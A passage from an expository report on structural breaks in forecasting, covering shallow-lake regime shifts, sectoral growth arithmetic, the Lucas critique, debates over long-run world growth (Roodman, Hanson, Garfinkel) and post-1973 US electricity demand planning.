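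Phosphorus stored in sediment could instead explain such delays. Scheffer (2001) points out in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that sediment stores phosphorus during the polluted years and releases it later, so the water can stay rich in nutrients long after the inflow has been cut. The delay would then be a time lag, and the lake would recover without further intervention. This explanation is weak for Lake Veluwe, where phosphorus in the water fell promptly but the water stayed murky. However, high nitrogen levels may have contributed, and Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot prove that a lake has alternative stable states.

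Interventions provide better evidence, because a temporary push should have a lasting effect only if the lake has a second stable state. At Great Linford in England, some gravel pits had been turbid for decades because of the way they were dug, while their neighbours were clear. In 1987 managers removed some of the fish from one turbid pit. The water cleared, and dense plant beds grew for the first time in the lake's 25 years. Scheffer and colleagues also describe four well-studied lakes that stayed clear for at least four or five years after fish removal, but they were not sure that all four would remain clear.

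Anyone who watched the plants in Lake Veluwe had a few years' warning. The plants covered about 60 per cent of the lake in the early 1960s and about 10 per cent in 1967 and 1968, according to estimates that Ibelings and colleagues reconstructed from counts of the birds that ate them. A manager could not have learned where the threshold was from experience with another lake, since *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* calculates different thresholds for different kinds of lake, lower for large and deep ones.

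### A small sector that outgrows a large one

A total can also change its behaviour when none of its parts do. Suppose one sector produces 1 per cent of an economy's output and grows by 40 per cent a year, while the other 99 per cent grows by 3 per cent. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share. If s is the fast sector's share, total growth is 3 + 37s per cent:

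| Year | Fast sector | Slow sector | Fast sector's share | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 115 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 28.9 | 133 | 18% | 9.6% |
| 15 | 156 | 154 | 50% | 21.6% |
| 20 | 837 | 179 | 82% | 33.5% |

A forecast that extends total output's initial growth of 3.4 per cent will be only 2 per cent too low after five years, but 14 per cent too low after ten and 47 per cent after fifteen. Each sector grew at a constant rate throughout, so no shock caused the error, though the forecaster may by then be looking for one.

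The change is visible much earlier in the sector figures than in the total. The fast sector grows by 36 per cent a year relative to the slow one (1.4 divided by 1.03), so the two are equal in size after ln 99 / ln 1.36, or about 15 years. If the fast sector's starting share is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, they become equal only seven and a half years later. The date depends much more on whether the 40 per cent growth lasts, and many young industries grow quickly for a few years and then slow down.

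A fast-growing sector can remain for a long time too small to have much effect on the whole economy. In Britain around 1830, the modern sector employed perhaps 10 per cent of the workforce, according to *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997). By some estimates, wages and living standards did not improve until the mid-1840s, two generations after the first great inventions.

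This kind of change has no hysteresis. If the fast sector stops growing after year ten, total growth immediately drops from 9.6 to about 2.5 per cent. The extra output remains, but a planner who has just adopted the higher growth rate will have to abandon it.

All of this assumes that a unit of one sector's output is always worth the same amount of the other's. But the two outputs are often complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without the other. The fast sector's product then becomes cheap as it becomes plentiful, and its share of spending can fall even as its quantity grows rapidly.

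Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how many per cent the ratio of the two quantities that people buy rises when their relative price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, the fast sector's share of spending grows. If it is below 1, the share shrinks. With the same two sectors and the same starting shares, a standard formula for combining them (constant elasticity of substitution) gives these growth rates for the total:

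| Elasticity of substitution | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 3.4% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

If the two sectors' outputs are complements, the fast sector never takes over. Even if it started with half of all spending, total growth would fall from about 19 per cent to about 4 per cent within ten years, because the slow sector would hold back everything else. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with rapid productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* concludes from this that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

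A planner therefore needs to know how the fast sector's share of spending is changing as well as how fast its output is growing. If output rises by 40 per cent a year while the share falls, the first table is the wrong guide. But the sector's effect on the rest of the economy can change. In a two-sector model by Yang and Zhu, industrial progress at first does little for income per head, because most people have to stay in farming to produce food. Industrial goods keep getting cheaper, and once their relative price drops below a threshold, farmers begin to use modern technology. Growth becomes sustainable only after this happens.

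### A constraint that stops binding

A binding constraint is the limit that currently determines how fast or how far a system can grow. For most of history, farmland was such a limit. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) models how an economy can escape this limit without any outside shock. Gary Hansen, who co-wrote the paper, is not the Hansen who tied stability to parameters.

Their economy can make the same good in two ways, which one can think of as farms and factories:

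Farms: Y = F × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × L^0.3

Factories: Y = S × K^0.4 × N^0.6

Y is output, K is capital, N is labour and L is land, which is fixed. F and S are the productivity of the two methods. In each 35-year generation, F rises by 3.2 per cent and S by about 52 per cent, whether or not anyone uses the methods. Hansen and Prescott named the methods after Thomas Malthus, who held that population growth absorbs gains in output, and Robert Solow, whose model describes modern growth.

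At first S is so low that factories would lose money, so everyone farms. Better farming methods raise output, but they also make the population grow, by about 11 per cent a generation, until income per head returns to its earlier level. Hansen and Prescott argue that this describes England before 1800 well. Real wages in 1264 were about the same as the average for 1750 to 1800. Between 1410 and 1510, after the Black Death, the population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50 per cent above their normal level.

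A factory becomes profitable once

S > (c/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and c is the cost of hiring capital. The right-hand side is what the inputs for one unit of output would cost at a productivity of 1. While everyone farms, w and c stay flat, so the threshold does not move. S keeps rising and must eventually cross it. Labour and capital then start to move into factories, and after three generations less than 1 per cent of them remain in farming. Since factories need no land, a larger population no longer pushes wages down, and income per head approaches a steady growth of about 2 per cent a year.

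Hansen and Prescott stress that "there is no change in the structure of the economy" at the transition, meaning that preferences, policy and the parameters of both technologies stay the same. But a planner's model that contained only farming would still have failed. The assumption that extra output means more people at the same wage was correct for five centuries, then badly wrong for the next two. Planners who relied on land as the scarce asset would also have had to reconsider. In the United States, the value of farmland fell from 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9 per cent in 1990.

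Planners cannot see such a change coming in the figures they normally follow. If factories have a tenth of the productivity they need, the threshold is about 190 years away, and if they have half, it is less than 60 years away. Wages and output per worker are the same in both cases. The cases differ in how much a method that nobody uses yet would cost compared with the one in use.

*Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) objects that Hansen and Prescott's model makes the Industrial Revolution inevitable only by assuming that the unused technology improves by 52 per cent every generation. This is a serious weakness because, if costs fall through production experience, as in Wright's law, a method that nobody uses does not get cheaper, and the economy could stay in farming indefinitely. Hansen and Prescott themselves note that institutions and policies can hold down factory productivity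 and so determine when, "if ever", the transition comes. The model shows that a smooth process can produce an abrupt change of regime, but it does not explain why the change came when it did.

Such a transition can make itself harder to reverse. With Hansen and Prescott's parameters and farm productivity held constant, ten times as much capital halves the productivity that factories need to stay in business, because extra capital earns less and less on a fixed amount of land. An economy that has built up capital would therefore keep its factories through a setback that would have prevented it from starting any before it had that capital. This protection lasts only while people keep replacing the capital, which in the model wears out within a generation.

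### People who respond to the policy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of unemployment and wage growth in Britain from 1861 to 1957. The Phillips curve, named after him, links low unemployment to high inflation. Many economists and policymakers came to treat it as a trade-off in which a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat more inflation.

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, his critique of 1976, explained why the menu might vanish as soon as a government ordered from it. He imagined producers who see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell whether demand for it has gone up or all prices are rising. They attribute part of the rise to demand and produce more. Output is therefore above its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected:

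output gap = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose that k is 0.5 and that inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years. A statistician would find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a per cent more output, and the fit would be good. The government then decides to keep inflation at 6 per cent:

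| Situation | Actual inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast from old data | Actual output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy begins, people have not noticed | 6% | 2% | +2% | +2% |
| People have come to expect 6% | 6% | 6% | +2% | 0 |
| Government returns to 2%, people still expect 6% | 2% | 6% | 0 | −2% |

The forecast is right at first, which makes the policy look like a success. Then the gain disappears and the inflation stays. If the government had announced the policy and people had believed it, there would have been no gain even at the start.

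The slope k can also change. It equals β × τ²/(τ² + σ²), where β is how strongly producers respond to a better price for their own product, τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general price level. With β at 1 and equal variances, k is 0.5. If an erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, k falls to 0.2, because producers learn that a price rise usually means inflation and respond less.

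Lucas's argument applies well beyond inflation. Economic models consist largely of people's decision rules, and the best rule depends on the policy people expect. A change in policy therefore changes the model that the government used to choose that policy. For example, earlier estimates of the effect of an investment tax credit treated the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that its effect on firms' desired capital could be about four and a half times as large if firms know that the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one, because they hurry to invest while it lasts.

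Planners can easily miss the warning signs that a structure is changing. Lucas observed that forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations, ignored data from before 1947 and adjusted the constant terms to absorb recent errors. He did not blame them, and their short-term forecasts were good. But these changes hid that the relationships were drifting, and accuracy over the next few quarters is no evidence that a model can predict the effect of a new policy. A planner who keeps having to correct the same equation in the same direction should suspect that people are adapting.

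In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which the Phillips curve menu did not allow for. According to Lucas, the models had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation, but not the adverse shift in the Phillips curve that followed. This fits his argument but does not prove it, and Keynesian economists attributed the shift mainly to other causes. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker sharply changed its policy to bring inflation down, which made a more direct test possible. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that the new policy had directly shifted the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but he found a substantial effect on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. This is probably because bond traders revise their expectations every day, while many wages and prices stay fixed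 for months or years. So Lucas was right that relationships can change with policy, but some change much faster than others, and a planner may be able to keep using the slower ones for years.

Reversing the policy does not quickly restore the old relationship. The last row of the table shows that returning to 2 per cent inflation lowers output until people believe that it will last. Lucas concluded that governments should compare fixed, publicly understood rules instead of improvising, because only then can they, or an outside observer, forecast how people will respond to each rule.

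## World economic growth: one accelerating law or several regimes?

The world economy has the longest record of accelerating growth, and researchers disagree about whether its structure ever changed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated that world output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output therefore doubled between 15 and 16 times, about once every 780 years on average, but the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

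Some researchers explain the whole rise with a single law, under which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Others see a few long periods of steady growth, separated by changes in structure. A planner who accepts the single law should expect growth to keep speeding up gradually, while one who believes in separate regimes should expect it to stay near its present rate until the structure changes again.

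### The single law

The law is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. It is the growth equation from Sandberg's overview, with φ equal to 1 + B, so growth is exponential when B is zero. If B is above zero, y reaches infinity in some year T, and solving the equation gives

y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

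growth rate = 1 / (B × (T − t))

where t is the current year. With B at 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed this law for world population in 1960. According to Roodman, they reasoned that a population grows exponentially when people do not affect one another. Two isolated populations that each grow by 1 per cent a year also grow by 1 per cent when counted together. But people copy one another's innovations, so a larger population has more to copy and can grow faster. The three researchers fitted the law to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They seem to have meant the fit seriously, but the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that the date was a joke.

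The law failed decades before that date. With B close to 1, as they had found, the growth rate should equal one divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7 per cent in 1968, 5 per cent in late 2006 and 10 per cent in late 2016. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and then fell by half.

It fell because the link between innovation and population had changed. For most of history, better ways of growing food meant more people. In the twentieth century, families in most of the world began to have fewer children as they became richer, and one leading explanation is that parents chose to invest more in each child's education. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Re-estimating the law with newer data does not fix it, but only postpones the year in which it predicts an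 infinite population. When Roodman fitted his own version to population figures up to 2019, the median estimate of that year moved to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

Michael Kremer gave the law an economic basis in 1993. In his model, more people have more ideas, everyone can use each idea, and the extra output supports more people at the same low income. He assembled population estimates for the last million years and, using data up to 1960, estimated B at 1.22. His data ended just before fertility fell and population stopped growing in step with output.

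### From population to output

The law may still hold for economic output, since people can turn innovations into higher incomes instead of larger families. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has four inputs, namely labour, capital, skills and technology. It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output per year. Over each generation, every input that receives investment grows by as many units as the economy was producing per year when the generation began. Doubling labour, capital and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again:

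| Generation | Output if technology stays the same | Output if technology also improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation. If the economy also invests in technology, output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Solow's standard model avoids this result because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy gets. Roodman found that once all the inputs respond to output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either grows explosively or decays.

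The accelerating law could hold even if discoveries get harder to make as people use up the easy ones, at least under Roodman's assumptions about investment. An exponent in his equations measures this effect and is negative when research gets harder. He calculated that runaway growth is possible as long as the exponent is above −9, and US data for 1930 to 2015 suggest it is about −3.

### Roodman's estimates

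Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve through the data and treated deviations from it as errors. In Roodman's model, random shocks feed into later growth, so an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel also delays everything built on it. Informally, the growth rate is the sum of s × y^B, a constant for depreciation, and a random shock at each moment. When Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE, one of 20 simulated histories took off by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE.

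His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the model the chance that it never happens is only about 1 in 10^69.

The result depends only moderately on the ancient figures, but noticeably on the most recent ones:

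| Data used | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with early output revised sharply down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with early output revised sharply up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |

With 19 more years of data, the date moved 16 years later, almost as fast as time passed. A planner would expect this if the law had stopped holding, but the date is uncertain enough that a temporary run of slow growth could also explain part of the shift.

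Roodman also checked whether the industrial revolution fits the law. He estimated the model using only data up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of these paths. He repeated the test for later years, adding the newly available data each time, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the law and its randomness were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no pattern over time. The clusters suggest that growth broke with the past in the nineteenth century and has recently been slower and steadier than the law implies.

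Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE, partly because he considers the birth of language a structural break, after which people could share ideas much more freely. When he fitted the law to the full million years, it implied a 98 per cent chance that humanity would never take off, so even his single law works best within one regime.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. In his equations, innovations spread instantly, and the equations leave out both the limits on energy and people's ability to change how much they invest. When he added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, output in the model exploded and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could turn sharply up or down, with artificial intelligence the most likely cause of an upward turn. He thinks the historical record should make forecasters less confident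 that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. Income per head in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, but he knows of no simple theory that explains why.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes much the same history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at one characteristic exponential rate. He started from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long that estimated output from population for early dates. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates, which extended the record back to two million BCE and gave him 54 data points. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

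He fitted the record in two ways. The simpler fit treats world output as the sum of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate, like the fast and slow sectors in the earlier example. This needed four terms, one of which Hanson could not interpret. His other fit combines three terms with the constant-elasticity formula, or CES:

total = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a simple sum. A value above 1 means the modes compete, which makes the changeover abrupt. A value below 1 means they complement each other, which makes it gradual.

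| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Became largest, sum | Doubling time, CES | Became largest, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Uninterpreted | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour. For the change to industry his estimate was only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories while factories supplied better farm tools. The new mode's weight in total growth rises from 10 to 90 per cent in ln 81 / (a × d) years, where d is the difference between the two growth rates. That gives about 2,400 years for the change to farming and 430 for the change to industry. On this reading, the industrial transition began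 around 1800, is now about half complete, and will last until about 2230.

Hanson's two fits have average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best single-law fit, a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2004. But each of his fits has eight adjustable numbers, and the hyperbolic curve has at most three. A more flexible formula will usually follow the past more closely, whether or not it describes the causes.

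Forecasts are a fairer test. Using only data up to 1900, Hanson's sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth. The years since 2000 provide another check, with Hanson's figures as real forecasts and Roodman's as a fit that already includes those years:

| Source of the figure | Growth in world output, 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|
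| Roodman's law, with infinity in 2047 | 2.6-fold |
| Hanson's CES fit | 2.7-fold |
| Hanson's sum | 2.4-fold |
| Actual, in Roodman's series | 2.0-fold |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson because De Long's series includes an extra fourfold gain between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Without that gain, the CES figure falls to about 2.4 and the sum's to about 2.1. The sum therefore did best in both tests, although Hanson prefers the CES fit.

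This preference affects his most striking claim. If the economy has changed modes before, it might do so again, and Hanson used the past changes to estimate how fast the next mode would be. In the CES fit each mode doubled more than a hundred times as fast as its predecessor. Applying the same ratios to a 6.3-year doubling time gives a next mode that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. With the sum, the range runs from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's forecasts also changed from one version to the next:

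| Version | Doubling time of the next mode | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks (CES) | Within the next century |
| December 2000 | Days | Within the next century |

*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short notice of the work, contains the earliest forecast. By December 2000, Hanson was describing the evidence as only weakly suggesting such a mode. His caution is justified because the CES estimate rests on three ratios, one of which compares the growth of the human economy with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. One of his timing rules also put the next transition in 1976 or 1996.

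If such a transition came, there would be little warning in total output. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its former value in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Roodman notes that a sequence of modes, each so much faster than the last, would also end in runaway growth if it continued. The two readings therefore differ more about what to expect until the next break than about the distant future.

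### Are the data good enough?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of artificial intelligence, has argued that the data are too poor to establish either a single law or a neat series of exponentials. Roodman used margins of error of 100 per cent either way for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 25 per cent for 1700. Income figures are even less certain. Roodman assumed $400 per person in 10,000 BCE, roughly subsistence, and filled the gaps between the few later estimates by letting income move with population. In his series, income therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think income rose in Europe after the Black Death.

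Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so growth before industry could have been exponential. It also includes values close to Roodman's 0.55, so the estimate does not rule out acceleration. Garfinkel gave it little weight because the population data are so unreliable.

Garfinkel finds it about as plausible that growth was episodic as that it followed a single law with random shocks. Hunting, farming and industrial societies differed in how they got energy, whether they could accumulate capital and how they found new techniques. He thinks the most likely alternative to a single law is that each kind of society had its own rough ceiling on growth, with irregular ups and downs below it. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event, also contributed to growth between 1500 and 1800. For the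 start of farming, he cites radiocarbon evidence that population growth sped up at different times in different regions. Roodman likes this part of the case best, although Garfinkel sees a substantial chance that such evidence is almost uninformative.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, defended a more continuous view. Suppose output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. From Roodman's starting figure of $1.6 billion, output would have reached about $21 trillion by the year 1, more than a quarter of the 2019 level, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But this argument also depends on the ancient figures. If output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much easier to believe.

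Christiano also doubted that a long list of differences between farming and industry is evidence of a sudden break. If many independent factors affect growth and each changes at its own time, their combined effect changes gradually. Garfinkel answered that the factors were probably not independent. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. One change could set off several others within a few centuries.

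Roodman accepted that growth may have been episodic, but he objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B equals 1, when any value above zero leads to infinity. He also asked for models that specify how large and how independent their errors may be. Otherwise any curve can fit any history, because any mismatch can be counted as error. He pointed out that an episodic past is no reason to expect steady growth, since Hanson had assumed an episodic past and did not forecast steady growth.

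The data from before about 1500 are too poor to show whether growth followed one accelerating law or several regimes. The later data are better and favour a change of structure, because Roodman's law predicted neither the surge of the nineteenth century nor the steadier growth since 1960. For a planner looking a few decades ahead, those errors matter more than the law's good fit over 12,000 years.

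### England from 1250 to 1870

England has unusually long records of wages and population, so researchers can look for the break more closely there. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates England's productivity, the output its economy gets from given inputs, for each decade from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are not a reliable measure of productivity, because they also rose whenever plague killed many workers and left more land for each survivor.

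Their simplest model makes this explicit:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

The number α measures how strongly extra workers on the same land push wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, by comparing the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s with the fall in population. Their estimate of 0.70 means that halving the workforce raises wages by about 62 per cent if productivity stays the same. Once α is known, any change in wages that population does not explain counts as a change in productivity.

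Between 1300 and 1450 England's population halved and wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until in 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This could not have happened if productivity had grown in between. During the seventeenth century the pattern changed, and England could support more people without the fall in wages that earlier experience implied.

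Bouscasse and colleagues then added capital, and in their main version they also let the importance of land decline after 1760. All three versions place the first break at about 1600, but they give very different pictures of the industrial revolution:

| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
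| With capital, land's importance fixed | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, land's importance falling | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In the last row, their preferred estimate, 1 per cent more land raised output by 0.54 per cent before 1760 and by only 0.29 per cent in 1860. Farming and firewood had tied energy to land, but coal and the steam engine removed much of that tie. As a result, doubling both labour and capital, with land and productivity unchanged, would have raised output by 38 per cent before 1760 and by 64 per cent in 1860.

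Much of what looks like a sudden acceleration of technology in the simpler versions of the model is therefore structural change in the fuller one. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the label depends on how detailed the model is. The choice still matters in practice, because an adviser who believed in 19 per cent productivity growth would look for its source in better techniques, while one using the fuller model would ask how much further the economy could reduce its dependence on land.

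The date of 1600 is less certain than it appears in the table. In the simplest version, there is only a 59 per cent chance that the break came before 1640. The method also allows just two changes in the average growth rate, one of them fixed at 1810, so a gradual acceleration would appear as a few steps. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also consistent with growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade, the rate implied by Kremer's population figures. A supporter of the single law can therefore accept the English evidence for the period before 1600, though the later change in the role of land is harder to fit into a law with constant parameters.

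Other historians have reached different results. Gregory Clark estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues found it 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They traced part of the difference to an error in Clark's better-known series. Their estimates hold up when they use other wage and population records, but depend on the assumption that wages reflected what an extra worker produced. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay, some of the apparent productivity growth would reflect a change in the labour market.

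### What a planner could have known in 1750 or 1800

Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) argued that higher incomes make the population grow, and that more people on the same land push incomes down again. He attributed the population growth to earlier marriages and fewer deaths from disease and extreme poverty. Hansen and Prescott later built both effects into their model of a farming economy.

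The Malthusian model describes English wages from 1250 to 1600 well, and the slight fall in real wages between 1730 and 1800 seemed to confirm it. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was already growing by then, but rapid population growth offset the effect on wages. A planner in 1750 who looked only at wages would have concluded that the old regime still held, about 150 years after it had begun to change.

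Wages and population together would have revealed more, but Britain held no census until 1801, and historians did not produce the population series that economists now use until the twentieth century. The old relationship between the two failed badly within a lifetime or two. The population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With α at 0.70 and no gain in productivity, that growth would have cut wages by 57 per cent, but wages rose.

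Energy gave an earlier sign. The Malthusian model assumed that production depended on land, and until people burned coal on a large scale nearly all energy did come from land, as food, animal feed or wood. The energy figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce for England and Wales show how that changed:

| Year | Coal's share of energy use | Total energy use, petajoules |
|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 11% | 65 |
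| 1700 | 50% | 169 |
| 1750 | 61% | 231 |
| 1800 | 79% | 517 |
| 1850 | 92% | 1,835 |

Nobody in 1750 had this table, but people knew the coal trade was growing. A planner who had written down the assumption that energy comes from land could have seen that it was failing. By 1800 the evidence was much stronger, because total energy use had more than doubled in 50 years while firewood use had declined.

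Even so, a planner in 1750 could not have told from the sign how far the change would go. Ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic had all grown for long periods before their growth faded. In the version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity grew by 3 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800. If land had kept its old importance, that growth would eventually have doubled wages, and population growth would then have prevented any further rise. With land's lower importance in 1860 and productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade, the long-run wage gain in the same model is 18-fold. Most of the fall in land's importance came after 1750, and a planner could not have foreseen it from any record of earlier growth.

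Malthus's assumption about population held for longer than his assumption about land. Given actual wages and working days, the same version of the model explains most of England's population growth from 1740 to 1860. Only in the late nineteenth century were higher incomes associated with smaller families. A planner in 1800 therefore needed a new account of what limited production, but could have kept using Malthus's account of population for several more decades.

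## Electricity planning before and after 1973

Unlike an English planner in 1750, who had no census to consult, American electricity planners two centuries later measured demand every year and published their forecasts. Their records show how long they took to notice that growth had slowed and what the delay cost.

### Seven per cent a year

From the end of the Second World War until the early 1970s, US electricity consumption grew by about 7 per cent a year, doubling roughly every decade. Growth was also steady, staying between 5.4 and 9 per cent in every year from 1961 to 1973, according to *National Energy Outlook* (1976), a federal government report.

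Utilities planned by extending this trend. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, most used simple trend lines that left out both the price of electricity and economic growth.

The method worked because several relationships held and reinforced one another. Each new power plant was larger and more efficient than the last, so the cost of a unit of electricity kept falling. Regulators passed the savings on to customers after a delay, so utilities made good profits in the meantime. Lower prices encouraged people to use more electricity, and the extra sales justified still larger plants. Demand also rose with the economy, growing about twice as fast as national output in the 1960s.

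While this lasted, planners lost little by ignoring prices, because prices moved in the same direction every year. Building too much also cost little. If a utility had 10 per cent more capacity than it needed, demand growing at 7 per cent a year used up the excess in about 17 months, and the new plant had probably lowered the utility's average costs. Building too little risked blackouts, so it made sense to extend the trend line and round up.

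### What changed, and for whom

The cost of new generating capacity began to rise before growth in demand slowed. Adjusted for inflation, that cost fell until about 1970 and then began to rise, partly because of stricter safety and environmental rules. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, and utilities' fuel costs per kilowatt-hour nearly doubled in 1974. Power from a new plant now cost more than power from the old ones, so expansion pushed prices up. Electricity consumption fell by 0.1 per cent in 1974 and grew by only about 2 per cent in 1975.

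The old relationships then worked in reverse. More than half of a utility's yearly costs were fixed, so if sales came in 10 per cent below plan, the cost of each unit rose by about 6 per cent, which discouraged sales further.

A planner who relied on a trend line would have seen a clear change in structure, but other models held up better. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a mid-1980s chapter on electricity and economic growth, compared absolute amounts instead of percentages. From 1947 to 1983, each extra dollar of gross national product (GNP), in 1972 prices, came with about 2.12 extra kilowatt-hours. In the early years the economy used only about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per dollar on average, so 1 per cent more GNP meant about 3 per cent more electricity (2.12 divided by 0.7). By 1983 the average was 1.57, so the same relationship implied only 1.35 per cent more electricity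 for 1 per cent more GNP.

An unchanged relationship therefore explains much of the slowdown, but not all of it. The actual ratio had fallen to about 1, and the National Academies acknowledged that the relationship itself might have changed in the mid-1970s.

Ritchie's *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* also finds that electricity consumption grew by roughly the same amount each year in the late twentieth century. Between 1960 and 1973, the country added about 78 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If it had kept adding that amount until 1990, consumption would have reached about 3,040 billion, some 12 per cent above the actual level of roughly 2,700 billion. With growth of 7.2 per cent a year, consumption would have reached about 5,550 billion, twice the actual level.

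A model that included prices also held up. In *The ORNL State-Level Electricity Demand Forecasting Model*, Chern, Dick and colleagues (1980) estimated how electricity demand in each state responded to prices, incomes and weather. They used data for 1955 to 1974, then added 1975 and 1976 and tested whether the relationships had changed. They found no "overwhelming evidence" of a change.

They estimate that a 1 per cent price rise lowers household demand by 0.4 to 1.15 per cent in the long run, depending on the region. From 1970 to 1982, electricity prices rose about 4 per cent a year faster than inflation, or 60 per cent in all. That rise alone would eventually leave household demand 16 to 42 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. In the model, households close only 18 to 43 per cent of the remaining gap between their current and long-run demand each year, so most of the effect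 comes well after the price rise.

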